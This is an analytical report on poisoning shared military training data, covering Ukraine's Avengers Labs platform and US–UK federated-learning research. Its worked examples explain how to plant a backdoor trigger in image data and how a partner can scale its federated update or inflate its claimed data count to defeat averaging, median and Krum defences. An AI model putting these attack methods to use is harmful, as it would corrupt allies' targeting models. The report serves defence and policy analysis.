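# Poisoning and Provenance in Training Data Shared Among Allies

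## How shared training data can be poisoned, and how allies mark intelligence

Data poisoning is the deliberate addition or alteration of training data to make the resulting AI model misbehave. Much of the writing on it concerns chatbots and text scraped from the public internet, but military alliances face a narrower version of the problem. Allied states have begun to pool images and other sensor data, and Ukraine already lets foreign partners train models on its battlefield imagery. A pooled dataset is training data that several states contribute and one or more of them use. A corrupted contribution from one state can reach the models of all the others.

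Intelligence services have long faced a similar problem with allies' reports they cannot check. They attach markings to those reports, some to show how far to trust the content and others to show who may see it. No government or alliance appears to have published a scheme for applying these markings to training data, so it is unclear whether they could work there.

### How a model learns, and how it learns the wrong thing

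An image-recognition model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, with more or less arbitrary values. Developers feed it a picture along with an annotation, the description attached to a training example, such as "tank". The model converts the pixels into a score for each category. Training software measures how far those scores fall from the annotation (the "loss") and nudges the parameters in whatever direction shrinks the gap. After many passes over many pictures, the parameters settle at values that keep the average loss low:

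average loss = (1/N) × Σ loss(model(imageᵢ), annotationᵢ)

The sum runs over all N examples and has no term for who supplied each image. An image from a careless partner therefore counts as much as one from a careful partner, unless the developers add a weighting.

A model trained this way performs poorly on anything missing from its training pictures. If every tank in the collection stands on summer grass, the model learns to treat the grass as part of the tank. One army may have thousands of pictures of a common truck but only a dozen of a rare air-defence radar. Its drones may all carry the same thermal camera, and it may never snow on its ranges. Pooling data can fill these gaps, because an ally may have the radar, a different camera and long winters.

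This is harder to do in practice. *Military AI Cooperation Toolbox*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, includes data sharing in its plan for US cooperation with allies but acknowledges how sensitive such exchanges are. Lin-Greenberg's *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already discussed political barriers to sharing the data that military AI needs. *Coalition Operations* (Probasco, Mayo and Kahn, 2026) describes coalitions whose staff track conflicting classification rules and national restrictions in "enormous spreadsheets". Any new record of how far to trust each picture would add to what they have to track.

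Suppose a poisoner takes 500 pictures of tanks, digitally adds a small yellow triangle to each hull, and changes the annotation from "tank" to "civilian truck", but leaves thousands of other tank pictures unchanged. To keep the loss low, the model has to label plain tanks "tank" and tanks with a triangle "civilian truck". Only the triangle reliably separates the two groups, so the model learns to rely on it. This hidden behaviour is called a backdoor, and the triangle is its trigger.

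Developers normally test a finished model on pictures they held back from training. Those pictures contain no triangles, so the poisoned model does about as well as a clean one. According to Hershkovitz (2026) in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv, an effective attack usually lowers accuracy by about 1 percent or less. If the enemy paints triangles on its tanks only when it mobilises, peacetime use will not reveal the backdoor either.

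Some poisoning has no trigger. An attacker can severely reduce a model's overall accuracy, though people tend to notice. The attacker can also change the annotations for one kind of vehicle, so that a model analyzing a drone feed under-reports it. Subtler attacks leave the annotations correct and alter the pixels slightly, so an inspector who compares an image with its annotation finds nothing wrong. The poison rate, the share of training examples that an attacker has corrupted, can be very small.

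Poisoning, which means tampering with training data, is easy to confuse with fooling a finished model. Hershkovitz illustrates latent poisoning with a well-known experiment in which a small sticker made vision models read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. But nobody had tampered with the training data in that experiment, and the sticker exploited a weakness left by ordinary training. Poisoning is a wider problem because it affects everyone who shares the data, not just whoever runs the model.

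### Five ways in

**An enemy can shape what sensors see.** Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes a Chinese army exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, in which the Red side placed decoy guns and false unit signatures across the range. The Blue side, using AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys and gave away its own firing points. It lost more than half of its fire units. Chinese companies sell equipment for this kind of deception, including full-scale inflatable radar vehicles with moving parts.

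The inflatables at Zhurihe deceived systems that were already trained. They become a training problem if somebody later files the pictures, labels the inflatables as real equipment and sends the files to the shared pool. Every file would be authentic, and nobody would have broken into anything.

**An intruder in a partner's network.** In this case, the intruder corrupts the data after it has been collected. Hershkovitz points to preprocessing, the stage at which software cleans and standardises the data. An attacker who controls the scripts or the storage can insert altered examples then, and standardising tends to remove the traces. The partner then passes the data on in good faith and will vouch for it if asked.

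**An insider or annotator** with legitimate access can do the same with less effort. Annotation is slow work that organisations often hand to contractors, and a dishonest annotator can scatter a few wrong answers among many right ones. Hershkovitz suggests that a coordinated 3 to 5 percent of annotators could systematically shift a model's behaviour. That figure deserves some caution, because he bases it partly on research into insincere answers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and a security-cleared annotation team is a rather different population.

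**An ally acting for its own ends.** A state might want its partners' models to miss a vehicle it exports, or to overstate the threat from a neighbour's army. Hershkovitz counts data partners among the insiders with privileged access to training pipelines, but none of his main real-world cases involves an allied government. The argument that an ally might poison shared data therefore rests on motive and opportunity. Dismissing it for that reason would be rash, since Probasco and colleagues list distrust of coalition partners among the obstacles to earlier attempts to make allied systems work together.

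**Honest error.** A tired annotator confuses two similar armoured vehicles, or a camera drifts out of calibration. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an explainer from a group that monitors civilian harm in war, notes that faulty sensors and wrongly annotated data can make military AI less reliable. This is not poisoning, because nobody intends it, but it is very probably the most common of the five.

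The image alone will rarely show whether a wrong label was a mistake or sabotage. A tank labeled "truck" looks the same whether the annotator was tired or paid to mislabel it. A tired annotator needs a second reader, whereas a hostile service inside an ally's network may be a reason to discard all the data that network has handled.

### Data corruption as a weapon

States and their advisers now discuss data poisoning fairly openly. According to Defense One, the Chinese military newspaper PLA Daily argued in May 2025 that the surest way to defeat an opponent's AI is to attack its data, algorithms and computing power together. The attacks on data it described include junk data, corrupted examples and changes to how a vehicle appears to radar, heat sensors and cameras. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers lists backdoor insertion among its techniques. China's forces evidently worry about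 their own data too, since recent Chinese guidance sets rules for how units collect, annotate and track it from start to finish.

Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should poison adversaries' training data as covert action. US law requires a presidential finding and notice to Congress for such action. He thinks the surest but riskiest method is to recruit an engineer who works for the other side. He also suggests placing agents in laboratories, military contractors or training-data repositories, where the corruption would be nearly impossible to attribute.

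Conti's intended targets are China and Russia, but a repository shared by four allied governments, each with its own staff and contractors, would seem at least as vulnerable to his method. He concedes that adversaries are developing the same techniques, and names American reliance on foreign-derived datasets as a weakness.

The lawyers Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen had already considered whether such operations would be legal. In a post for the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), they concluded that poisoning China's AI data would probably not amount to a use of force, and that carefully designed operations need not break international law. They added that they were not advocating such operations.

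Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis makes data corruption a possible military strategy. They point to the US military's Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders analyse data and has supported targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran.

All this is evidence of interest, but there is no publicly known case of anyone poisoning a coalition's shared dataset. Hershkovitz presents four real-world cases: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which users taught to produce racist abuse in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a public collection of image links; a Russian-linked network that plants false material where AI developers may collect it; and corrupted data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin. None concerns a military dataset. The warfarin case was a research study, and the Wikipedia and LAION work came from researchers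 who wanted to show that such attacks were practical.

It is hard to say how much comfort to take from this. A successful backdoor is designed to go unnoticed, and a government that found one in allied data would have good reasons to keep it secret.

### Provenance and the three markings

Hershkovitz doubts that any single defence will reliably keep poisoned data out. As a more modest, practical aim, he says security agencies should be able to trace data to its origin, follow its route into the system, and judge how far to trust it, and should have a plan ready in case that trust proves misplaced.

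The first two of these concern provenance, the record of where data came from, who has handled it and what they did to it. A good record lets investigators trace a bad example back to its source, and may deter insiders, but it also generates a lot of extra data to store and manage. Cryptographic signatures can strengthen the record by showing whether anyone has changed a file since its owner signed it. A signature made at the camera would expose later edits by an intruder who lacked the signing key. It would not detect the inflatable radar, which was fake before anyone photographed it, or stop an ally from signing files it had doctored itself.

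For the question of confidence, and for control over where information goes next, intelligence services have conventions of their own.

- **Source grading**, in the form known as the Admiralty code, gives a report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the item. The two grades are separate, so an analyst can record that a usually reliable source has sent something doubtful.
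- **Originator control**, which US agencies abbreviate to ORCON, means that the agency that produced a piece of information must approve its further distribution. A recipient who wants to pass it on has to go back and ask.
- **A release marking** names the states or groups that may receive the information, for example "REL TO" followed by a list of country codes. Holders of the information should not pass it to anyone outside that list.

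These practices are hard to borrow for training data mainly because originator control and release markings protect confidentiality by limiting who may see data, while poisoning is a failure of integrity, in which someone has wrongly made or altered the data. A poisoned picture can carry a correct release marking and have its originator's approval for every transfer. Source grading does assess whether content is believable, but analysts developed it for reports they could read and weigh one by one, and a pooled dataset may hold a million pictures, too many to assess that way.

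### Four states and a million pictures

Suppose four allied states pool 1,000,000 annotated images of vehicles, and each trains its own models on the whole pool. State A contributes 600,000 images, State B 250,000, State C 100,000 and State D 50,000. An intruder has penetrated State D's network, and none of the four states knows it yet.

Suppose the intruder adds the yellow triangle and the false annotation to 500 of State D's tank pictures. That is 1 percent of State D's contribution and 0.05 percent of the pool. An inspector who draws 1,000 pictures at random from the whole pool has about a 61 percent chance of drawing none of the 500. If the inspector has reason to suspect State D and can still tell its pictures from everyone else's, 1,000 draws from those 50,000 should include about ten poisoned pictures, and the chance of drawing none is below one in 20,000.

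Someone who samples a poisoned picture may not recognise it, especially if the trigger is less conspicuous than a yellow triangle. But the second search at least gives someone a poisoned picture to examine, and it is possible only because a record shows which pictures came from State D. If the coalition merges and shuffles the files without keeping that record, a warning about State D's network gives all four states reason to doubt all one million pictures.

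## Ukraine's battlefield image platform and its foreign users

The closest real counterpart to that four-state pool is Avengers Labs, a Ukrainian platform where approved companies train AI models on images from the war. British documents call it Avengers AI Labs. Ukraine apparently supplies all the images and foreign firms only train on them, so it is not yet a fully pooled dataset. But a bad image can still end up in the models of every state that uses the platform.

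### What Ukraine has opened, and to whom

Avengers Labs holds about 5 million annotated still images from battlefield footage, showing tanks, artillery, air-defence systems, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, the system Ukrainian forces use to follow and manage the battle. The DELTA team also built Avengers Labs and keeps adding images, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*.

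Ukraine relies on these frames itself. A detection system trained on them processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month inside DELTA and, by the ministry's count, detects 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. Other models trained on the same frames help fly drones. Commonly, an operator chooses a target and the drone steers itself through the last stretch of the flight, but some drones fly to an assigned area and look for targets on their own. A wrong annotation is most dangerous for these drones because no operator has looked at the target first.

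Ukraine's government announced on 12 March 2026 that it would open the data to foreign partners. Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* (2026) that allies and foreign companies had been asking for access. According to Interfax-Ukraine, Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said arms manufacturers would train models on the ministry's platform without direct access to sensitive databases.

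An arrangement with Germany followed in April. Ukraine said it would give German partners information from DELTA and other military systems to train and improve their models (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Antoniuk does not report whether the Germans receive copies or have to work inside a Ukrainian system. The difference matters because deleting a bad frame in Kyiv would not remove a copy stored on a German server.

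The British arrangement is better documented. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent*, which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy and Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed in Kyiv on 24 August 2026, is not legally binding. In it, the two leaders agreed to respect each side's sovereignty over its data, develop models together and work on "joint assurance". They did not define that term, which usually means gathering evidence that a system is fit to rely on. They also agreed that the results may go to trusted allies by mutual consent. A model that a British firm trains on Ukrainian frames could therefore end up with a third state that has never dealt with the platform.

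In return, the Prime Minister's Office's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) promises Ukraine expert support from British universities, researchers and technology companies. Three British start-ups, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral, are already involved in pilot projects. One project uses Ukrainian data and British technology to turn buried fibre-optic cables into a sensor that will guard a British defence site, and officials suggest that airports, prisons and railways might use it later. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Britain was also considering using the Avengers data for decision support and target identification.

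On 25 September, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen firms to propose uses for the platform. It particularly wants technology that keeps working when communications or satellite navigation fail. *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine anonymises the data and delays its release to protect personnel who are still fighting. Firms work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*, which relays the Ukrainian ministry's announcement, adds that nobody can transfer data out of the system by other means. More than 30 Ukrainian companies already use the platform, and soldiers are using three products that developers tested there.

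British officials present this as the first time Ukraine has opened its wartime data to another government. That seems to conflict with the German arrangement and with a June 2025 agreement that, according to the UK government, would feed front-line datasets into British production lines. Livingstone's explanation is that Ukraine had shared training data with allies before, but had not let a foreign country into the system it uses to train models. The Ukrainian ministry says other partner countries can join. There do not seem to be any publicly reported talks with a named third state about Avengers Labs.

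The Brave1 Dataroom, which is easy to confuse with Avengers Labs, is a separate platform for training military AI. Brave1, a technology cluster backed by the Ukrainian government, created it with the American software company Palantir. The Dataroom focuses on aerial threats, especially the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches in large numbers. Its visual and thermal images come from material service members collected, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training* that only Ukrainian companies could use the platform in January 2026, mainly because the information is so sensitive. By June, more than 100 were using it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom* treats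 Avengers Labs as the route for foreign firms.

### One frame's route to a British model

When a Ukrainian reconnaissance drone films a Russian howitzer, Russian forces can affect the footage by changing what is in front of the camera, and the drone's crew can affect it by how they fly and what they record. The public announcements describe no check at this stage, such as a digital signature that the camera applies to each file.

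The footage then goes into DELTA, where an intruder with a stolen login, or a soldier with a real one, might replace the file or change its accompanying report. The announcements do not describe how DELTA guards against this. Commanders' use of DELTA probably provides some protection, because if they fire on the howitzer and find nothing there, somebody has a reason to correct the report. The Ukrainian ministry says DELTA records more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets every day, so many sightings must be tested this way. This would not help if somebody altered a file a month after the battle had moved on.

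Someone then has to choose which frames to include. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, together collecting many terabytes of footage daily. Only a tiny part of that can reach a collection of 5 million frames. The ministry says it adds data with practical value in combat, but does not say who decides what qualifies. A dishonest selector could make every model trained on the collection worse at finding one type of howitzer in snow without faking anything, by leaving out most winter pictures of that howitzer.

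An annotator then draws a box around the gun and labels it "artillery". Annotating 5 million frames at 30 seconds each would take nearly 42,000 hours, or about 23 years of full-time work for one person. Ukraine must have used a large team, or software that proposes the boxes for people to approve, or both. A large team is harder to vet, and software that already mistakes one vehicle for another will propose the same mistake as training data. No public document explains who the annotators are or whether a second person reviews their work.

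The ministry anonymises the frame, waits out the delay, and then makes it available on the platform. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's access, could still alter it there. The published checks at this stage mostly concern the companies. An applicant must not have owners, beneficial owners or managers with ties to the aggressor state, own a business there, be under sanctions, or be located or operate in temporarily occupied territory. The full conditions are in Resolution No. 310, which the Cabinet of Ministers adopted in March 2026.

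This vetting should make it harder for a Russian front company to study the collection for gaps. But it only establishes who owns a company, and a respectable company can still train on a false picture. The ban on transfers has a similar limit because it covers only data going out. The announcements do not address whether users can add or change anything. If users can only read the frames, a hacker who breaks into a British firm cannot poison them for everyone else.

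Finally, the firm trains its model. One of its engineers could tamper with the training code or mix in bad images from elsewhere. The frames have to stay on the platform, but a trained model has to leave it to be used in a drone, as the three products now in battlefield use presumably did. Anything false the model learned from the frames would leave with it.

Britain does plan to check finished models. The UK government describes an AI Model Arena, a secure platform that will assess up to 100 models at a time for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* announces a competition in this arena for software that lets drones in a swarm recognise objects on land. Assessors judge suppliers by their models' performance, and promising firms then work with more representative data and with feedback from live exercises. The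 competition's sponsor is a taskforce with £100 million to get AI into military use quickly, as the UK government's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)* explains.

The competition notice mentions neither Ukraine nor Avengers Labs, so it is unclear whether the dozen firms will go through this process. It would be useful if they did, because a live exercise might well reveal a model that is generally bad at finding howitzers, though it probably would not reveal a backdoor.

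### When a decoy becomes poison

Images of decoys like the inflatables at Zhurihe could reach the platform without any intrusion. The reasoning below is based on how such a dataset works, not on any known Russian action against Avengers Labs.

If Ukraine wastes a shell on a plywood howitzer, the enemy has deceived a sensor and the people watching the screen. The decoy corrupts the training data only when someone adds the image to it with the label "artillery".

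This counts as data poisoning only if the enemy meant to affect the dataset, for example if a headquarters set out dummies because it expected them to end up there. A battery commander who sets out a dummy to draw fire is probably not thinking about training data, and in that case the false annotation is an honest Ukrainian error. Ukraine and its partners have advertised the platform widely, so an enemy planner could learn without spies that footage from the front becomes training data.

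Decoys harm a dataset when their images are mislabeled. A picture of a plywood gun labeled "decoy" is valuable because it teaches a model to distinguish decoys from real guns.

Camouflage works in the opposite direction. Developers training an object-detection model normally treat everything outside the annotated boxes as background. If an annotator misses a howitzer under a net, training penalises the model for finding it, and enough such examples would teach the model to ignore howitzers under that kind of net. Ukraine already uses AI at the front to detect camouflaged equipment, according to *Development of interceptor drones*, an article on the Ukrainian news site Censor.net. The accuracy of a model used for this is limited by how well annotators spotted camouflaged equipment in its training images.

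A patient enemy might even create a backdoor this way. It could fix the same unusual metal panel to dozens of burnt-out vehicles, which annotators would correctly label as wrecks. A model trained on those images may learn to associate the panel with wrecks. If the enemy later fixes the same kind of panel to working guns, the model may fail to detect them. Neither a signature nor a second annotator would catch this, because every frame is authentic and every label is correct.

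The enemy might be able to supply enough frames. Five hundred would be 0.01 percent of the 5 million, and a camera recording 30 frames a second produces that many in about 17 seconds. Dataset builders usually avoid keeping hundreds of near-identical frames, so the enemy would need more than one short clip, but footage of a few dozen vehicles from several drones might be enough.

Still, the enemy could not choose which footage the ministry selects, see what the annotators wrote, or test whether the decoys had affected the model. Infrared cameras would expose some decoys, because a plywood gun does not heat up like a real one that has been fired, and footage of a strike may show what a target was made of. An insider with access to the annotations could do far more harm with far less effort. Using decoys is cheap, however, and armies set them out anyway.

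Decoys also make the 70 percent figure harder to interpret. The ministry does not explain how it counted "all enemy targets", or how often the system reports a target that is not there. If the same annotators also labeled the test frames, a plywood gun they had mistaken for artillery would count as a correct detection whenever the model made the same mistake, which would inflate the score.

### What the locked platform protects

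Ukraine has good reasons to keep the frames in one place. An AI specialist known as "Walrus", who develops drones for Ukraine's National Guard, told Euromaidan Press that training footage could reveal areas of operations, tactics and targeting. If a dozen British companies each held a copy, Russia could get the footage by breaking into the least careful one.

A single keeper also helps protect the data's integrity, although the two governments say less about this. Ukraine can correct a bad frame once, and nobody goes on training with an old copy. The correction would not undo what existing models have already learned from the frame, but if Ukraine logs which company trained on which frames, it can work out whose models need attention after a warning about a particular unit or annotator. Neither government has said publicly whether the platform keeps such a log.

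The drawback is that Britain has to rely on Ukraine's own checking, and how heavily depends on what companies can see. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister when the platform opened to partners, described it much as Svyrydenko did, as a way to train models without direct access to sensitive information. That might mean that engineers can see the frames but not the DELTA records behind them, in which case they can at least check a sample for odd images. It might also mean that they submit their code and receive a trained model without seeing the frames at all. Under either reading, a company cannot take a sample away, examine it with its own tools, or pay someone else to annotate it again and compare the results.

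Anonymising the data probably makes it harder to tell whether forty pictures of a howitzer show forty guns or one dummy filmed forty times. An investigator needs the place, time and unit to work that out, but Ukraine needs to hide those details from Russia.

Ukraine could get round this by keeping the real details to itself and giving each frame a code that is always the same for a given unit, camera or annotator. A British company could then notice that one annotator's work differed from everyone else's without learning that person's name, and ask Ukraine to investigate. The codes would need some care, since a long series of frames from one unit may reveal a pattern even without the unit's name. Neither government has said whether the platform has such a system.

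Keeping everything in one place also concentrates the risk. A dishonest administrator of the Ukrainian collection could corrupt the training data of every company that uses it, whereas one at a British company could corrupt that company's models. The foreign users would have no earlier copy of their own to compare the data with.

The two governments' announcements are silent on most of what a cautious user would want to know:

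- who annotates the frames, and how often two annotators agree
- how Ukraine validates a frame before adding it, and what it does about suspected decoys
- whether anyone outside the ministry has audited the collection
- whether Ukraine would tell foreign users that it had found a bad frame, and how quickly

Resolution No. 310 or the companies' licence agreements may cover some of this, and a country at war has good reason not to publish its procedures in detail. But publishing an overall error rate for annotations would probably not help Russian forces, and ministers could share the rest with Britain in confidence.

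Britain could also test the finished models without Ukraine's help, using photographs of real vehicles, dummies and camouflaged equipment taken on its own ranges, where it knows for certain what each object is. This would show whether a model generally mistakes dummies for real vehicles. To look for a backdoor, Britain would want to examine the frames and their history. The "joint assurance" in the August declaration gives it an opportunity to ask for both, and the two leaders said then that further arrangements would follow within a few months.

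## Sharing models instead of data in a US and British research programme

Ukraine keeps its images in one place and brings the developers to them. Federated learning moves even less data, because each partner trains on its own images at home and exchanges only changes to a shared model. Partners never receive each other's images, but this does not necessarily protect them from an ally's poisoned data.

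The US Army Research Laboratory and Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) studied this approach for military coalitions in the Distributed Analytics and Information Sciences International Technology Alliance (DAIS ITA). IBM led the universities and companies that did much of the work. Cardiff University's *International alliance on distributed analytics via artificial intelligence and machine learning* mentions funding of up to $80 million over ten years from 2016, but the programme ended after five. In its final report, DAIS ITA (2021) counted almost 500 external publications and described the work as basic research. Most of it consists of algorithms and small demonstrations rather than fielded equipment.

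*Federated Learning for Coalition Operations* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways for allies to build a model together. They can pool their training data at a partner with enough computing power, or they can train separately and exchange models. Exchanging models makes sense when the data is too bulky to send or would reveal details of the equipment that collected it. *A Conceptual Architecture for Contractual Data Sharing in a Decentralised Environment* (Barclay, Preece and colleagues, 2019) adds that a shared image may reveal the camera's location.

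### One training round

Tuor, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning*, another paper from the programme, divide a training round into four steps. For the four states that earlier pooled a million images, a round would go like this:

1. Each state takes the same copy of the shared model and trains it briefly on its own images. The parameters shift a little, and differently in each state.
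2. Each state sends its new parameters to a server. The images stay at home.
3. The server averages the four sets of parameters, giving more weight to states that trained on more images.
4. The server sends the average back to everyone, and the next round starts from there.

The average in step 3 is

shared parameters = Σ (nᵢ × parametersᵢ) / Σ nᵢ

where nᵢ is the number of images that state i used. State A has 600,000 of the million images, so its parameters get a weight of 0.60. State B gets 0.25, State C 0.10 and State D 0.05. The rounds repeat until the model stops improving.

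Sharing models works about as well as pooling data when the partners hold similar data. Verma, Julier and Cirincione (2018), in *Federated AI for building AI Solutions across Multiple Agencies*, split a standard collection of handwritten digits at random among ten simulated agencies. A model trained on the whole collection classified 98.8 percent of the digits correctly, and the federated model approached that figure over successive rounds. Passing a single model from agency to agency for training also worked well.

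They then gave each agency only one digit, so that one held all the sevens, another all the eights, and so on. Averaging now produced very poor results. The travelling model did even worse, because after each stop it identified every digit as the one it had just trained on, which is right 10 percent of the time.

Real allies probably fall between these two cases, since they patrol different regions and encounter different equipment. As a remedy, the researchers gave every agency 128 examples of each digit, about 2 percent of the collection, and accuracy recovered to nearly its earlier level. But those examples are a small pooled dataset that all ten agencies train on, so they need at least as much checking as a large one.

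### Deciding what to accept from whom

The programme's researchers allowed for different levels of trust among allies. Verma, Calo and colleagues (2018), in *Self Generating Policies for Training Data Curation in Coalition Environments*, argued that people would struggle to write good rules for accepting data by hand, because the right rule depends on the data on offer. They proposed software that examines the data and writes the rules.

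*Self Generation of Policies for Training Data Curation*, by Abu Jabal, Witherspoon and colleagues, describes a demonstration from the same year that involved the United States, Britain and an invented country called Kish. Software hosted by the Americans, called a "data curator", decided what to train on. At first it followed a human administrator's rule and rejected everything from Kish, the less trusted partner. In a second scenario it wrote its own rules, and could accept Kish's data for some categories of object and refuse it for others. In a third, it judged the data's quality directly instead of relying on Kish's reputation. It also checked whether the new data raised the model's F1 score, a measure that combines how many objects a model finds with how often its detections are right.

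The 2019 coalition paper gives definitions for these judgments. Verma and colleagues define the quality of a dataset by its distance from the truth, and its value by how much it changes what a model decides:

value of new data J, given existing data I = distance between decision(I + J) and decision(I)

The curator accepts an offer only if it does well enough on both measures, but neither protects much against a poisoner. Because the coalition does not know the truth about every image, in practice the curator checks whether new data is consistent with data it already considers safe. The value formula measures the size of a change, whether for better or worse. Value also depends on what the curator already has, so images that would pass if they arrived first might fail if they arrived second. *Managing Training Data from Untrusted Partners Using Self-generating Policies* (Verma, Calo and colleagues,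 2019) lists the order of arrival among the problems that such software has to handle.

The coalition paper also offers a rule of thumb for when a partner gains from sharing:

Q_new × (1 − ν_new) > Q_old × (1 − ν_old)

Here Q is the number of distinct examples and ν (the Greek letter nu) is the share of them that are wrong. The rule means that a partner should accept data if it ends up with more good examples than it had before. Suppose 1 percent of State A's 600,000 images contain honest mistakes, leaving 594,000 good ones. State D offers its 50,000 images, of which an intruder has poisoned 500. State A would then have 643,500 good images, so under the rule it should accept them. The images would probably pass the F1 check too, because 49,500 useful pictures should improve the model and a backdoor does not show up in ordinary tests. The rule is sensible for the scattered mistakes that tired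 annotators make, but it was not designed for 500 mistakes that all teach the model the same thing.

In their work on agencies, Verma and colleagues suggest different ways of exchanging models for different levels of trust. A cooperative partner could run the lead agency's software on a schedule, which allows averaging in every round. A warier partner could take a copy of the model and train it privately, and the most guarded could hand over only a finished model. These arrangements mostly address whether the partner trusts the lead agency. The lead agency may have good reason to distrust a finished model from the most guarded partner, because it has had the least chance to observe that partner.

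The coalition paper also proposes using each ally's model only on inputs that resemble its training data. The researchers illustrated this with a curve for an electronic component measured at three sites, a much simpler problem than recognising vehicles. Barclay and colleagues suggest that rules could set how much each partner's model contributes to the combined one.

Tuor and colleagues did test a way of screening data. Whoever wants the model first trains a small "benchmark" version on a few examples known to be correct. Each partner runs this version on its own data and measures the loss for every example. The server uses those losses to set a cut-off, and partners leave out any example whose loss is above it. In simulations with at least 100 partners, screening improved accuracy by up to 25 percent compared with training on all the data. In one test, the researchers mislabelled about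 37.5 percent of a set of handwritten characters, and the model trained on the screened data still did nearly as well as one trained on clean data.

This screening could be very useful against honest mistakes. It might even catch the 500 tanks with yellow triangles, because a benchmark model would recognise a tank where the annotation has "civilian truck", and the loss would be high. But each partner does the screening on its own computers, so an intruder who controls State D's computers can skip it. Tuor and colleagues say openly that they assume the partners are trusted and cooperative.

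### Poison without a poisoned picture

In a federated system, State D sends the server a long list of numbers, and an attacker who controls State D's computers can change those numbers without altering the training images. Researchers call this model poisoning. An inspector could check all 50,000 of State D's images and find nothing wrong.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018), which DAIS ITA lists among its results, compared the two kinds of poisoning. In its simulation, ten partners trained a model to recognise small grey pictures of clothing. A malicious partner wanted the model to mistake a particular sandal for a sneaker. It first tried ordinary data poisoning, adding 1,000 copies of the sandal labelled "sneaker" to its own data. This had no effect on the shared model because averaging diluted that partner's update.

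That is a point in favour of federated learning, though it may not apply to the yellow triangle. The other nine partners had plenty of correctly annotated sandals to counteract the poison. No honest state has pictures of tanks with yellow triangles, so the honest partners' data would do less to counteract that poison.

The malicious partner then altered its update to push the shared model towards the wrong answer, and multiplied the result by ten to cancel out the averaging. After three rounds the shared model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence. It still did well on ordinary test pictures.

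For example, one parameter of the four states' shared model might be at 1.00. States A, B and C, which have 95 percent of the weight between them, each send an update that would raise it by 0.10, so together they add 0.095. The intruder in State D wants to lower it by 0.50. With 5 percent of the weight, that update subtracts only 0.025, and the parameter still rises to 1.07. But the intruder can multiply the update by 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05. State D then sends −10.00, the server subtracts the full 0.50, and the parameter falls to 0.595, even though State D is the smallest contributor.

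The weights may also be unreliable. They depend on how many images each state used, and nobody outside State D can count its images. If State D claimed 500,000 images instead of 50,000, its weight would rise from 5 percent to about 34 percent.

An inspector who suspected State D could sample its pictures in the pooled version of this example, but would have none to sample in the federated version. The server could at least keep a signed copy of every update. For a model with 25 million parameters, each stored in four bytes, copies from 100 rounds with four states would take up only about 40 gigabytes. They would show which state sent a suspicious update, but not which image, annotator or intruder caused it.

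Barclay and colleagues propose a fuller record, borrowed from manufacturing. A factory's "bill of lots" lists the actual batches of parts in a product, so the factory can trace a faulty part back to its supplier and forward to other products. Their version for a combined model would list each partner's model, the data and staff behind it, and the rules and weights used to combine the models. The partners could store this record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single member can rewrite. The proposal depends on State D describing its own data truthfully.

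### Limits, medians and the partner with unusual data

The obvious defence against a scaled-up update is for the server to shrink any update that exceeds a cap. If the cap in the example were 0.50, State D's −10.00 would become −0.50, and its effect on the parameter would return to 0.025. A patient intruder could still push in the same direction every round. DAIS ITA's researchers combined a cap with a second step that keeps only the largest changes in each update. DAIS ITA rated this work's maturity at level 3 on the usual nine-level scale, roughly a laboratory proof of concept.

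Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with a calculation that a single extreme value cannot easily distort. One version takes the median of the partners' updates for each parameter. Another, Krum, adds up the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours and uses only the update with the smallest total.

Bhagoji and colleagues defeated both defences. Krum chose the malicious partner's update in 26 of 40 rounds. Against the median, the attacker did not need to scale up its update, and the model gave the wrong answer with confidence close to 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. This is good evidence that neither method is safe by default. However, the tests date from 2018 and used small models and one attacker among ten partners, so they are a poor guide to how well the defences of 2026 work.

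Small coalitions can also have too few partners for Krum, which needs at least 2f + 3 to cope with f bad ones. Guarding against one bad partner therefore takes five, and the example has four. Krum uses only one partner's update in each round, which wastes most of the allies' data. An ordinary median weights every state equally, so State D would count as much as State A, which has twelve times as many images.

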